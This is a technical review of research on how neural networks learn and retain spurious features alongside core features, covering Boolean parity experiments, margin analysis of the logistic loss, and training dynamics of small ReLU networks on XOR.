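Qiu and colleagues measured how much a spurious feature delays learning of the core feature by counting the epochs a network needed to reach a core correlation of 0.95. They varied the degree of the spurious function while keeping the string length and core function fixed, and used p = 0.5 as a control. Simpler spurious features caused longer delays, but even one almost as complex as the core feature caused a noticeable delay. This result is harder to reconcile with the idea that only very easy cues do harm.

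Raising the correlation strength p had little effect on the number of epochs up to about 0.8, after which the number rose substantially. In the parity runs, convergence was much slower once p passed 0.9. The paper's theory partly explains this. After a network has fully learned the spurious feature, the gradient towards the core feature is multiplied by 4p(1 − p), which is 0.64 at p = 0.8, 0.36 at 0.9 and 0.19 at 0.95.

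That factor changes smoothly, so it doesn't produce a threshold by itself. Qiu and colleagues hypothesize two causes. At the start of training, the gradient for the spurious feature may exceed the gradient for the core feature only if p is high enough. At high p, it may also be much harder for gradient descent either to learn the core feature or to unlearn the spurious one.

Parity runs also varied a lot between repetitions when both p and the degree of the spurious feature were high, while the staircase runs were consistent. A single parity curve from those settings is therefore weak evidence of how a typical run behaves.

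The two kinds of function also differ in the order of learning. In the parity runs, the network's decisions followed the spurious feature almost completely before the core feature emerged. In the staircase runs, the network learned both features at once, from the shorter products in each to the longer ones. The two-stage account behind several debiasing methods, in which the spurious feature is learned before the core feature, therefore fits only the parity runs.

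### Separate neurons for each feature

Qiu and colleagues tracked neurons' input weights to see which neurons the network used for each feature. They did this in two settings, both with p = 0.9. The first had a degree-4 spurious parity and a degree-10 core parity, and the second had a degree-7 spurious staircase and a degree-14 core staircase.

Some neurons developed large weights on the spurious bits early in training, and these weights changed little afterward. Other neurons, which had not taken part in this early rise, later developed large weights on the core bits. The networks therefore learned the core feature without having to overwrite the spurious weights, which helps explain why the spurious feature persisted.

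Training a smaller network would help show how general the result is. A hundred neurons are probably more than enough for two functions of this kind. In a network with barely enough neurons for the core feature, training might have to convert spurious neurons to core ones, and the spurious feature might be lost.

A four-layer network trained on staircases of degrees 10 and 14, again at p = 0.9, showed a similar division. Qiu and colleagues sorted its neurons into core and spurious, layer by layer from the bottom up. Neurons in each hidden layer took their input mainly from neurons of the same type in the layer below.

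For image networks, they instead refitted the last layer twice, once to predict the core feature and once to predict the spurious one. They then counted the neurons whose weights exceeded a threshold in each case. The last column below gives the overlap expected if the two sets were drawn at random from the 2,048 final activations of the ResNet-50 they used.

| Dataset | Core neurons | Spurious neurons | Shared | Shared by chance |
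|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 135 | 72 | 6 | 4.7 |
| Domino | 86 | 81 | 5 | 3.4 |
| CelebA | 149 | 134 | 12 | 9.7 |

Domino images join two small pictures, one for each feature, and CelebA is a dataset of celebrity faces. Qiu and colleagues interpret the small overlap between the two sets of neurons as evidence that image networks also form two separate subnetworks. But the overlap is no smaller than expected by chance, so the counts are weak evidence that training keeps the features separate. They do show that a classifier can read the two features mostly from different neurons.

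Removing the shared neurons is a better test, though the results are mixed. On Waterbirds, removal lowered the decoded correlation from 0.834 to 0.779 for the bird and from 0.826 to 0.816 for the background. On Domino, it made almost no difference. On CelebA, it lowered the decoded spurious correlation from 0.578 to 0.447, a large drop for removing only 12 of 134 neurons.

### Retention at high p and forgetting near 0.6

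The central experiment used the parities of degrees 4 and 10 and varied p. When p was high, the decoded spurious correlation stayed high after the network had learned the core feature, even with extended training. The total weight in the spurious subnetwork also stayed high in both the hidden and last layers. Adding a regularization penalty to the loss didn't remove the effect.

The last-layer weights give some evidence about whether the output still used the spurious feature. Before any retraining, the average last-layer weight was 0.97 for spurious neurons and 1.53 for core neurons in the parity case, and 0.77 and 1.38 in the staircase case. In both cases, the average for spurious neurons was more than half that for core neurons. The spurious feature therefore probably still contributed to the margin, but this isn't certain because large weights on different neurons can cancel. Comparing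 the margins on examples where the spurious feature agrees with the label to those where it disagrees would settle the question, and this takes little compute on Boolean data.

At p of about 0.6, however, both the decoded spurious correlation and the total weight in the spurious subnetwork declined as the network learned the core feature. The Boolean runs used no weight decay by default, so the decline presumably came from the training loss rather than from a penalty on large weights.

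At both high and low p, the spurious feature stopped growing when the core correlation began to exceed the spurious correlation. This crossing happens at a correlation of 0.5 or below, because the two can't sum to more than 1. Afterward, the spurious feature stayed on a plateau at high p and shrank at low p, so a measurement taken at the crossing would not have separated the two outcomes.

The result at 0.6 qualifies the paper's best-known claim. In the abstract of a 2023 workshop version, Qiu and colleagues wrote that networks do not forget spurious features even after learning the core features perfectly. In their 2024 ICML abstract, they again wrote that spurious features "are not forgotten even after core features are fully learned", with no condition on p. In their results section, however, they say that retention depends on the strength of the correlation. The evidence supports this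 narrower claim, because the weak spurious features faded while the strong ones stayed.

How much the qualification matters depends on the data. At p = 0.6 the correlation between the spurious feature and the label is only 0.2, compared with 0.8 at p = 0.9. Waterbirds, at p = 0.95, is well into the range where the abstract's statement seems to hold, but the statement is too strong as a claim about neural networks in general.

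The experiments don't establish the value at which networks start to forget the spurious feature rather than retain it. Networks take longer to learn the core feature above 0.8, but the spurious feature could start to fade at a different value. A declining curve also doesn't mean that the feature disappears completely.

Qiu and colleagues describe the decline as a kind of in-distribution forgetting, since the training distribution never changed and the spurious feature predicted the label as well at the end as at the beginning. In the better-known "catastrophic forgetting", a network loses what it learned before when it trains on different data. Qiu and colleagues also point out that forgetting isn't always desirable, and that someone who wants a network to learn a diverse set of features might do better to identify the spurious neurons and freeze them.

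### Deeper networks, limited data and images

Qiu and colleagues report that deeper networks behave the same way on the Boolean data. Limiting the number of training examples made a larger difference. They repeated the parity experiments with fixed training sets of 20,000 and 40,000 strings, and the staircase experiments with 60,000. In the parity experiments, many runs ended with a low core correlation, and the outcome depended heavily on the random initial weights.

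In a harder staircase task, with a spurious staircase of degree 10, a core staircase of degree 14 and 60,000 examples, networks trained at p = 0.9 ended with a core correlation of 0.56 (equivalent to 78% accuracy), compared with 0.76 (88%) for networks trained on balanced data. With unlimited data, the spurious feature mainly delays learning of the core feature, but with a fixed dataset it can leave the core feature permanently less well learned. For such runs, it makes little sense to ask what happens after the network has learned the core feature, because it never fully learns it.

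The same difficulty affects the image experiments. In the standard Domino data, with p = 0.95, the core picture was a truck or an automobile. The spurious picture was a handwritten 0 or 1, a handwritten 7 or 9, or a dress or coat, in increasing order of difficulty. Only 10,000 truck and automobile images were available, and the core correlation stayed well below 0.9. In the Domino network used for the neuron counts, the decoded spurious correlation was 1 and the decoded core correlation was 0.804. The network clearly encoded the spurious feature, but it had only partly learned the core feature.

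Qiu and colleagues also built a harder Domino dataset, with cats and dogs as the core feature and trucks and automobiles as the spurious one. At the end of training, the core correlation was 0.375 at p = 0.95, compared with 0.70 on balanced data. The spurious feature considerably impaired learning of the core feature, even though distinguishing trucks from automobiles is a real image-recognition task rather than a trivial cue such as a digit's shape.

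Networks pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs kept a low spurious correlation throughout Domino training, including at high p and with spurious features of differing difficulty. But pretrained networks often have a very high decoded core correlation before Domino training begins, so their curves show little about how a network first learns the two features.

Waterbirds requires a pretrained network, because a network that starts from random weights doesn't learn to recognise the birds. The decoded background correlation of 0.826 means a probe identified the background correctly about 91% of the time. But a network pretrained on photographs could probably tell water from land before its first Waterbirds example, so the score can't separate what the network retained from pretraining from what it learned from the correlation between background and bird type.

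When Qiu and colleagues trained on Coloured MNIST at p = 0.9, reliance on colour spiked early. The results resemble those of the parity runs, as do the results for Waterbirds and the standard Domino data. This resemblance supports using parity as a simplified model of these benchmarks. It also means that the benchmarks mostly share one kind of spurious feature, which is much simpler than the core feature.

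### Shared inputs, spare neurons and learning rates

The biggest limitation of the Boolean design is that the core and spurious features occupy different bits. A neuron can specialise in one feature by having weights only on that feature's bits, and weights on spurious bits don't help compute the core function. The separation into two subnetworks may therefore be due as much to the layout of the data as to how networks learn. In a photograph, a bird and its background share edges, colours and textures, so the same neurons could represent both. Learning the core feature might then alter the spurious feature, strengthen it or leave it unchanged, and the Boolean runs don't show which.

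Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that real data may not meet the assumption of complete separation. They give the example of text, where removing a negative word from a sentence can change its meaning, so the spurious cue can't be fully separated from the content that determines the label. On two text datasets, MultiNLI and CivilComments, they found that training curves varied in ways that nobody fully understands. They also note that it would be hard to prove that core and spurious subnetworks stay separate, even on Boolean data.

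The learning rate may matter as well. The Boolean runs used a single small learning rate by default, and the reported checks vary weight decay, depth and momentum. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found that large learning rates make networks more robust to spurious correlations and improve their use of invariant (core) features. The retention at p = 0.9 and the decline near 0.6 may therefore depend on the training settings. The finding doesn't show that a large rate would erase a learned parity, since a network can become more robust while still encoding the spurious feature.

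Even extended training is finite, so a curve that looks flat over a run could be falling too slowly to notice. Distinguishing a true plateau from a very slow decline requires working out how large a spurious margin the loss favours as the core margin grows.

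## Why the loss leaves the spurious feature in place

Take a network with core margin c and spurious margin s, so that majority examples have margin c + s and minority examples c − s. Its average logistic loss is

L(c, s) = −p·log φ(c + s) − (1 − p)·log φ(c − s)

where φ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) is the sigmoid, the probability that the network gives the correct class at margin m. For each core margin, one value of s makes this loss smallest. If that value fell to zero as c grew, a long enough run would remove the spurious feature. For any p above 0.5, however, it only falls to half its starting value.

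### Before the network learns the core feature

When c = 0, the loss is lowest at s = log(p/(1 − p)), which is 2.197 for p = 0.9. The sigmoid of that margin is p, so the confidence of a prediction based on the spurious feature equals the feature's reliability. Qiu and colleagues prove that no classifier that uses only the spurious bits can achieve a lower loss.

The gradients at initialization explain why a network would learn a simple spurious parity first. The gradient on the spurious bits is proportional to p − ½ and the gradient on the core bits to ½. This difference alone would favour the core feature, but each gradient also has a factor that shrinks exponentially with the degree of the parity. If the core parity has a much higher degree, the spurious gradient is far larger unless p is close to ½.

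The same loss explains why a learned spurious feature scales the core feature's gradient by 4p(1 − p). An example's contribution to the gradient on c is 1 − φ(margin). With c = 0 and s at its best value, this is 1 − p for a majority example and p for a minority example. Weighting by group size gives p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p). Without a spurious feature, every margin would be zero and the average contribution would be ½. The core gradient is therefore 4p(1 − p) times the size it would have without the spurious feature, or about 0.04 times at p = 0.99. The lemma assumes that one part of the network already gives the best spurious output and that the rest outputs roughly zero, so it describes only the start of core learning.

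### As the core margin grows

At the best s, the two groups' contributions to the gradient on s cancel:

p/(1 + e^(c+s)) = (1 − p)/(1 + e^(c−s))

Writing u = e^s and a = e^c turns this into a quadratic,

(1 − p)a·u² − (2p − 1)u − p·a = 0

with one positive root. Qiu and colleagues found the best s numerically and don't give this solution, but it has a fairly simple form:

s = s∞ + arcsinh(e^(−c)·sinh s∞), where s∞ = ½·log(p/(1 − p))

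The second term equals s∞ at c = 0 and then shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−c).

| Core margin c | Best s, p = 0.6 | Best s, p = 0.9 | Best s, p = 0.95 | Best s, p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.405 | 2.197 | 2.944 | 4.595 |
| 1 | 0.278 | 1.571 | 2.173 | 3.654 |
| 3 | 0.213 | 1.165 | 1.575 | 2.540 |
| 5 | 0.204 | 1.108 | 1.486 | 2.331 |
| no limit | 0.203 | 1.099 | 1.472 | 2.298 |

At p = 0.9, the core margin overtakes the best spurious margin when c reaches 1.42, and from then on the core feature determines every decision. Most of the decline in s has happened by c = 3.

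In the calculation above, with p = 0.9, the best s approaches 1.099 as c grows. The ratio s/c therefore goes to zero, falling from 0.39 at c = 3 to 0.11 at c = 10, but s does not. Qiu and colleagues remark that the loss is lowest as c goes to infinity, "at which point" s goes to zero. The remark may come from the fact that at infinite c every finite s gives zero loss, including s = 0. At every finite c, however, adding the best spurious term lowers the loss. The reduction is 41% at c = 3 and approaches 40% as c grows, although in absolute terms it becomes tiny, about 0.00002 at c = 10.

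Their numerical results are consistent with the formula. They report that the curves start at log(p/(1 − p)) when c = 0, and they conclude that the spurious weights tend towards significant values at high p even when the network is confident in the core feature. They attribute this to finite training, which keeps c from growing without bound. That explanation isn't needed under the formula, because s would stay above 1.099 even with unlimited training.

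They also found that the slowdown in core learning eases later in training. When s is at its best value, the core gradient rises from 4p(1 − p) of its isolated size towards the square root of that fraction. At p = 0.9 it rises from 0.36 towards 0.6, and at p = 0.99 from 0.04 towards 0.2.

The limit comes from the exponential tail of the logistic loss. When both margins are large, the loss is close to

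e^(−c)·(p·e^(−s) + (1 − p)·e^s)

so c only scales the whole expression and no longer affects which s is best. A loss with a heavier tail would keep even more of the spurious feature. If the loss at margin m were 1/(1 + m), the best s at p = 0.9 would be (1 + c)/2, which grows along with the core margin.

### What the argument assumes

Qiu and colleagues treat the network as two separate subnetworks, one that reads only the core bits and one that reads only the spurious bits. They assume that the core subnetwork outputs exactly c or −c on every input, that the spurious subnetwork outputs exactly s or −s, and that the spurious subnetwork stays at its best value while the core subnetwork learns. They base these assumptions on their experiments and don't prove that training leads to such a state. The loss is an average over the whole distribution, which fits runs with new examples in every batch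 but not runs on a small fixed dataset.

The core margin does not have to be the same for every example. If it varies but has the same distribution in both groups, then at large margins the factor e^(−c) becomes an average of e^(−c), and the best s is still s∞. A real image dataset could easily fail this condition, for instance if the birds in the minority group were harder to recognise.

Another of their lemmas explains why a spurious neuron doesn't turn into a core neuron. A ReLU neuron receives gradient only from examples on which it is active. If the spurious bits alone determine when the neuron is active, the core bits are still independent and uniformly random among the active examples. No single core bit is then correlated with a core parity, so the average gradient on each core weight is zero. By the same reasoning, the average gradient on the neuron's spurious weights and output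 weight is zero whenever s is at its best value. Almost nothing changes such a neuron except the slow decline in the best s and the randomness of SGD.

The lemma requires the absolute values of a neuron's core weights to sum to less than the absolute value of any one of its spurious weights. This condition seems too weak. The spurious parity in the main experiment has degree 4, and four spurious weights of equal size cancel on 6 of the 16 possible inputs. On those inputs, the core bits determine whether the neuron is active, however small their weights. The argument does work if the absolute core weights sum to less than the smallest absolute total that the spurious weights produce on any input. Qiu and colleagues also infer that learned spurious neurons use up capacity, so a small network might never learn the core feature.

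The argument doesn't explain why probes recovered the spurious feature less and less when p was about 0.6 but not when it was high. The best s falls by half at every p. The absolute values differ a lot, and noise in training may disrupt a margin of 0.2 more easily than one of 1.1, but the loss alone doesn't predict that a probe would fail.

### Adding weight decay

Weight decay changes the calculation because large margins need large weights. In a two-layer ReLU network, doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weight leaves the function unchanged, and the cheapest way to divide the weights makes the penalty proportional to the margin. Suppose the two subnetworks stay separate and a unit of spurious margin costs r times as much as a unit of core margin. The penalty then removes the spurious margin completely if

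2p − 1 ≤ r

With r = 0.5, this covers any p up to 0.75. At p = 0.9, even a very weak penalty lowers the final s from 1.10 to about 0.55 but doesn't remove it.

Weight decay could therefore eliminate a weakly correlated spurious feature but only shrink a strongly correlated one. That fits the retention that Qiu and colleagues saw at high p with regularization, but it can't explain the decline near p = 0.6 if those runs used the default of no weight decay. The penalty also stops the core margin from growing indefinitely, so any remaining spurious margin stays a fixed fraction of it.

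### Slow convergence in linear classifiers

Nagarajan and colleagues had earlier studied the same problem in linear classifiers. Their simplest dataset has one core and one spurious number, and only four kinds of point. Gradient descent on it converges to the direction of the widest-margin classifier, which ignores the spurious number. After a long run, though, the spurious share of the weights seemed to have stalled, at a higher level for higher p.

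Their theorem says how slowly the ratio of the two margins falls. It holds under these conditions:

- the core features fully determine the label, and their distribution doesn't change between training and test data;
- given the label, the core and spurious features are independent;
- the spurious feature takes only the values +B and −B in training, and the input lists the two kinds of feature separately;
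- the core features have the same distribution in the majority and minority parts of the training set;
- the classifier is linear, starts with all weights at zero, and minimises the exponential loss e^(−margin) with infinitely small steps.

After a sufficiently long training time t, and up to constant factors, the ratio of spurious to core margin lies between

ln[(k + p)/(k + √(p(1 − p)))] / (M·ln(t + 1)) and ln[p/(1 − p)] / ln(t + 1)

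Here the maximum-margin classifier is scaled so that its smallest margin on the training set is 1. M is its largest margin on that set, and k = 2(2M − 1)/B². Both bounds are zero at p = 0.5 and rise with p. Because the ratio falls in proportion to 1/ln t, halving it requires roughly squaring the training time, for example from a thousand steps to a million.

For the four-point data with B = 1, Nagarajan and colleagues also solve for the two weights exactly. The sum c + s equals ln(1 + 2pt) and the difference c − s equals ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t). At p = 0.9 this gives:

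| Training time t | Core margin c | Spurious margin s | s/c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 2.02 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 4.12 | 1.08 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 6.40 | 1.10 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.08 |

They explain the result as slow unlearning. Early steps raise the spurious weight in proportion to 2p − 1 because all examples have similar losses at first, and later gradients are too small to undo this quickly. In this example, however, the spurious weight never falls. It rises to ½·ln(p/(1 − p)), the s∞ derived above, so their explanation is a fair description of the ratio but not of the weight itself. Their general proof also bounds the spurious margin above by the same value.

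A network that learns the spurious feature first is in a different position, because it starts above the limit. Their equations for the logistic loss, applied to c and s as if these were two free weights, show what would happen from c = 0 and s = 2.197. The spurious margin falls to 1.53 by the time c reaches 2.6, and to 1.12 when c is 6.4, and it never drops below 1.099. In a real network each margin depends on two layers of weights, so the timing would be different. (The paper's upper bound for the logistic case prints the fraction inside the logarithm upside down, which would make the bound negative.)

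To test the effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues built a control dataset from two copies of the same images. They added a spurious feature that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other, then duplicated the first copy until it outnumbered the second 10 to 1. Duplicates add no new points to fit, so any difference comes from how often each point occurs. Training on the duplicated data made networks more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature, for a fully connected network on handwritten digits and for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. These results are good evidence that frequency alone matters at ordinary training lengths, but they don't show whether the effect would fade with more training.

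### When a fixed dataset makes reliance permanent

In the cases above, the spurious feature becomes less important relative to the core feature as training continues. On a fixed dataset, this may not happen. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that a linear classifier on random features of images needs larger weights to fit more training examples. Fitting only the small minority group therefore takes relatively small weights. A classifier can use the spurious feature for the majority group and small additional weights to correct the minority, which may require smaller weights overall than fitting every example through the core features.

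They call this a geometric skew. Let κ be the weight size needed to fit the minority group through core features, divided by the size needed to fit the whole training set that way. With B = 1, and ignoring small correction terms, the spurious weight of the widest-margin classifier is between 1 − 2√κ and 1/κ − 1. The data conditions listed above still apply, except that the core features can now differ between the two groups. The lower bound also requires that fitting the minority group take less than about half as much weight as fitting the majority. At κ = 0.04 the spurious weight is at least 0.6, so reversing the spurious feature lowers a majority example's margin by at least 1.2. The examples closest to the boundary have margin 1, so they would be misclassified. More training wouldn't help, because gradient descent converges to this classifier.

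Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) prove a stronger result in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. Their theorem gives conditions under which the spurious margin is larger than the core margin. The earlier theorem guarantees a positive spurious weight, but they point out that this can coexist with perfect test accuracy. They also object that simplicity bias describes only early training and doesn't explain why a network fails to learn the more predictive feature later.

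Each input in their data consists of the spurious feature multiplied by B, the label itself as the core feature, and d − 2 coordinates of Gaussian noise. With n training examples, k of them in the minority group, the theorem says there are constants C₁, C₂ and N₀ such that the widest-margin linear classifier has s > c with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n) whenever

n > N₀, 0 < k < n/10, d ≥ C₁·k·log(3n), B > C₂·√(d/k)

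Accuracy on new minority examples is no better than chance when the minority group is small, the noise has enough dimensions, and the spurious feature is large in the input.

The proof relies on memorisation. The classifier's weights on the noise are the sum of the minority examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. A minority example's own noise vector then adds to its margin in proportion to d, while the effect on majority examples averages zero and its typical size grows only like √d. The spurious feature also needs less weight than the core feature. At B = 10, a margin of 1 takes a weight of 0.1 on the spurious feature, compared with 1 on the core feature. In the balance of gradients that fixed s earlier, only the minority examples limit s, and they no longer do so once the classifier has memorised them.

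Puli and colleagues ran this setup with B = 10, d = 300 and 1,000 training examples at p = 0.9. The classifier reached 100% training accuracy and a loss of about 10⁻⁹. On new examples, its accuracy was about 90% in the majority group and 30% in the minority group. It had fewer weights than training examples, so the failure doesn't require more parameters than data. A corollary proves this for d below n, provided the minority group is small enough. The theorem doesn't obviously cover this run, because with about 100 minority examples its condition on d holds only if C₁ is below about 0.37.

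If large margins on easy examples are the cause, a loss that discourages them should help. Puli and colleagues prove that when d is below n, a linear classifier with exactly equal margins on all training examples must ignore both the spurious feature and the noise. The same follows from c and s, since c + s equals c − s only at s = 0, whatever p is. They tested four losses that penalise margins beyond a certain size, and all four raised worst-group accuracy over standard training:

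| Dataset | Standard loss | Four margin-limiting losses |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 70.8% | 75.9–80.5% |
| CelebA | 72.8% | 79.4–82.8% |
| CivilComments | 60.1% | 67.8–69.9% |

These are averages over only two runs. The equal-margin theorem also doesn't apply to these networks, because they had more parameters than examples. Still, the improvement on every dataset makes it likely that the shape of the loss contributes to reliance on spurious features in real networks. Worst-group accuracy doesn't measure the spurious margin, so it is unclear whether that margin went to zero.

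The results of standard training on CelebA also varied by more than 20 points with the learning rate and weight decay. The best standard model came from a run with larger values of both, stopped at epoch 13, when the loss was about 0.4 in both groups. Puli and colleagues suggest that these settings make training unstable enough to keep margins from growing, which would have a similar effect to their modified losses. Their evidence is a comparison of loss curves from two runs, so the explanation is plausible but still needs a direct test.

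## The training path of a small network learning XOR beside a spurious cue

The loss calculation assumes a network that already has separate core and spurious parts. It doesn't show that training from random weights produces one. LaBonte and Muthukumar analyze how a two-layer ReLU network trains from random weights on the XOR data, where the label is −x₁x₂ and the third bit, x₃, agrees with the label on a share p of examples. They prove that if x₃ is extremely strongly correlated with the label, the network still relies entirely on x₃ at the point where it would otherwise have learned XOR. In their simulations with a constant p, the network learns XOR late and keeps some of the spurious feature.

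### Training both layers at once

Each neuron's input weight vector starts in a random direction with length θ, and its output weight starts at +θ or −θ. The network's output is the average over its neurons. Every SGD step updates both layers.

Earlier theoretical work simplified this procedure. Qiu and colleagues calculated gradients for a network trained one layer at a time but didn't derive its final test error. Other work used a squared-error loss and replaced the network with an approximation similar to the neural tangent kernel. LaBonte and Muthukumar call their analysis "end-to-end" because it follows training from the random initial weights to the accuracy on each group, without freezing a layer or linearising the model.

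Training both layers matters because they amplify each other. While the network's output is close to zero, the weight on x₃ in a neuron with output weight a changes at each step by about

η · a · (p − ½)

where η is the step size. If a stayed fixed, the weight would grow by the same small amount every time. With p = 0.9, η = 0.05 and a = 0.01, it would reach only 0.05 after 250 steps. In joint training, a grows along with the input weights, so each step is larger than the one before, and after 250 steps the weight is more than ten times as large.

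Glasgow (2024), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks with near-Optimal Sample Complexity*, proved that without a spurious feature, the same kind of network can learn XOR of two bits among d from roughly d examples, up to a power of log d. This takes on the order of log(d)/η steps. With this result as the benchmark, LaBonte and Muthukumar ask what the network has learned by about that time if x₃ is correlated with the label.

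### Sign alignment and exponential growth

The analysis divides training into phases and gives their lengths up to constant factors. The last column sets those constants to 1, so it shows only relative lengths.

| Phase | Length in steps | What happens | d = 100, η = 0.05, θ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ia | √(log d / d) / η | Spurious weights take the sign of the output weights | 4 |
| Ib | log log d / η | Spurious weights grow exponentially | 31 |
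| II | (log d / log log d + log(1/θ)) / η | Spurious growth slows and the core weights stay small | 152 |

A neuron with a positive output weight pushes the prediction towards +1 whenever it is active. If its weight on x₃ is positive, it is active more often when x₃ = +1, which is when the label is usually +1. If its weight on x₃ is negative, the neuron tends to push the prediction towards the wrong label, and the gradient moves that weight up through zero. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that output weights never change sign, so when the two signs disagree, the spurious weight is always the one that changes. Their plots show the absolute value of each weight, so some of the curves fall to zero and then rise again.

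This phase is short because the misaligned weights are small. In a random vector of length θ, each of the d weights is typically about θ/√d in size, or a tenth of the output weight when d = 100. At p = 0.9 and η = 0.05, each step moves the spurious weight by a fiftieth of the output weight, so crossing zero takes about five steps.

Once the signs agree, the spurious weight grows exponentially at a rate of p − ½ per unit of training time, where one unit is 1/η steps. At p = 0.9 and η = 0.05, the weight doubles about every 35 steps.

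The core weights grow too, but more slowly at first. A neuron's core weights receive a gradient only from inputs on which x₁ and x₂ decide whether the neuron is active, which requires the contributions of all the other bits to nearly cancel. At the start of a run with d = 100, this happens on about 11% of inputs, so the initial gradient on the core weights is about a tenth as large as the gradient on the spurious weight. This ratio shrinks like 1/√d as inputs get longer. LaBonte and Muthukumar describe the spurious feature as having a head start at this stage, since nothing is yet suppressing the core feature.

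The noise bits were one of the harder parts of the proof because a network has many more weights on them than on anything else, and even modest growth in all of those weights could obscure both features. LaBonte and Muthukumar show that the gradient on these weights is almost exactly parallel to them, and that its main contributions nearly cancel.

By the end of Phase Ib, the spurious weight is the largest part of every neuron, and the network predicts x₃ on nearly every input. The margins can still be very small because they are proportional to the square of the spurious weight. A decision-based score would already be at its maximum before most of the growth in the spurious margin.

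### Slower growth and a suppressed core feature

Phase II takes up most of the run. In this phase the margins are nearly equal and opposite: if majority examples have an average margin of m, minority examples have about −m. The spurious weight w then changes at each step by about

η · w · (p − φ(m))

with φ the sigmoid, as before. At p = 0.99 the factor in brackets is 0.49 when m = 0, 0.26 when m = 1 and 0.04 when m = 3. The weight keeps growing, but more and more slowly.

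Two effects now actively suppress the core feature. First, majority examples have large positive margins, so they contribute little to the gradient, and the minority examples that the network gets wrong are too rare to compensate. Second, the spurious weight is so large that it determines whether a neuron is active, and the bits x₁ and x₂ almost never change the outcome. A neuron's core weights receive gradient only when these bits affect whether it is active.

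This is also where the proof needs its extreme condition on p. When m is large, p − φ(m) is close to e^(−m) − (1 − p), so the spurious weight keeps growing only while the minority share, 1 − p, is below e^(−m). The analysis follows the network until m is about log log d, when e^(−m) is about 1/log d, so the minority share has to be much smaller than 1/log d. Phase I doesn't need this condition and holds for a constant p.

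### The main theorem

The theorem concerns the limit as the input length d grows. Suppose the minority share shrinks faster than 1/log d, and the step size, network width, initial weights and batch size satisfy certain conditions. Then, with probability approaching 1, the trained network's accuracy approaches 100% on the majority group and 0% on the minority group. This happens after about as many examples as the network would need to learn XOR without the spurious feature.

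"About as many" covers two cases. If θ shrinks only like a power of 1/log d, the example count matches Glasgow's up to factors of log log d. If θ shrinks like a power of 1/d, the number of steps has exactly the same order of magnitude as Glasgow's, but the batches must be much larger. LaBonte and Muthukumar regard the second case as a strong result because the network sees far more data and still doesn't learn XOR. They add that the smaller starting weights slow XOR learning, which makes the comparison less clean.

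The theorem applies to one stopping time. It doesn't imply that the network would never learn XOR with more training. It also doesn't establish whether a network forgets the spurious feature after learning the core one, because the network still hasn't learned the core feature when the analysis ends.

It is also hard to say which real datasets the theorem covers. Its condition concerns a sequence of problems in which the minority share keeps shrinking, so no single dataset strictly meets or fails it. If the threshold 1/log d is applied to one dataset anyway, it is about 0.22 at d = 100 and 0.07 at d = 1,000,000. A Waterbirds-like minority share of 0.05 would not exceed it until d reached about 485 million.

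### A constant majority share

If p stays constant as d grows, the Phase II formula has a fixed point. The spurious weight stops changing when φ(m) = p, or

m = log(p/(1 − p))

which is the spurious margin that minimises the loss before any core learning. At p = 0.9 it is 2.197.

LaBonte and Muthukumar first suggest that the spurious weight overshoots its fixed point and then shrinks, which would weaken the suppression of the core feature and could let the network learn it. Overshoot seems unlikely at their settings of p = 0.9 and η = 0.05. Each step near the fixed point closes about 2% of the remaining gap, so the weight should approach from below without passing it. They also prove, for a simplified version of the equations with very small steps, that the weight approaches the fixed point monotonically when the core weight is zero.

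The same simplified equations give a better explanation for the fall in the spurious weight. Even at the fixed point, the minority examples keep pushing the core weights up, and a growing core weight pushes the spurious weight down. On this account, the fall results from core learning and doesn't have to precede it.

The simplified equations also limit how far the spurious weight can fall. In these equations, the spurious margin is the square of the spurious weight. The margin can't drop below half its fixed-point value, because at that level the gradient pushes it back up whatever the core margin is. The weight can therefore lose at most 29% of its size. At p = 0.9, it can fall from 1.48 to no lower than 1.05. The loss gave the same limit for a network with two fixed subnetworks, and here the limit applies to a training path.

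### What the simulations show

LaBonte and Muthukumar trained networks of 10 neurons on 100-bit strings, using batches of 5,000, a step size of 0.05 and initial weights of length 0.01. They compared a run on ordinary XOR data with runs at several correlation strengths.

When the minority share was large enough, several neurons gained core weight around step 500, after the network had trained on about 2.5 million strings. The spurious weights rose exponentially, as the theory predicts, and then declined. The neurons ended up in two separate groups, and those with large core weights had small spurious weights. The core group was larger when the minority share was larger. Even in runs with a weak correlation, the network retained some of the spurious feature.

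The paper shows this retention only in simulations, not in a theorem, and the abstract calls the evidence for the constant-p case "preliminary". The plots show individual runs without error bars. A feature that is "not fully forgotten" may still have declined considerably, so the finding is compatible with the fading that Qiu and colleagues saw near p = 0.6, although their spurious feature was a four-bit parity and they measured it partly with a probe.

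The small width makes the result more informative than it may look. Six neurons are enough to represent XOR and x₃ exactly, so a network of 10 has only four to spare, whereas the Boolean networks of Qiu and colleagues had 100 neurons. The split into two groups evidently doesn't require a large surplus. (A single bit is about the cheapest spurious feature to store, so a harder one might not survive in so small a network.)

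In a separate set of runs with 50 neurons, LaBonte and Muthukumar tracked the average margin of each group. With a small minority share, the minority margin became strongly negative and stayed roughly opposite to the majority margin. With a larger share, the minority margin recovered, and the network eventually classified both groups perfectly. Half the gap between the two curves is the average spurious margin, so the curves can be used to trace that margin through training, but LaBonte and Muthukumar use them to discuss accuracy rather than forgetting.

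The simulations are also far outside the theorem's conditions, if one takes those conditions literally at d = 100:

| Quantity | Condition in the theorem | Value at d = 100 | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | well above log⁵ d | 2,071 | 10 |
| Step size | well below 1/log³ d | 0.010 | 0.05 |
| Batch size | well above d·log⁶ d/θ² | about 9.5 billion | 5,000 |

Conditions of this kind have no exact meaning at a single value of d, and proofs often need much stronger assumptions than the behaviour requires. The appendix also includes runs with d = 1,000 and width 100. But because of the gap between the theorem and the simulations, they are mostly separate pieces of evidence.

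### When the core weight overtakes the spurious weight

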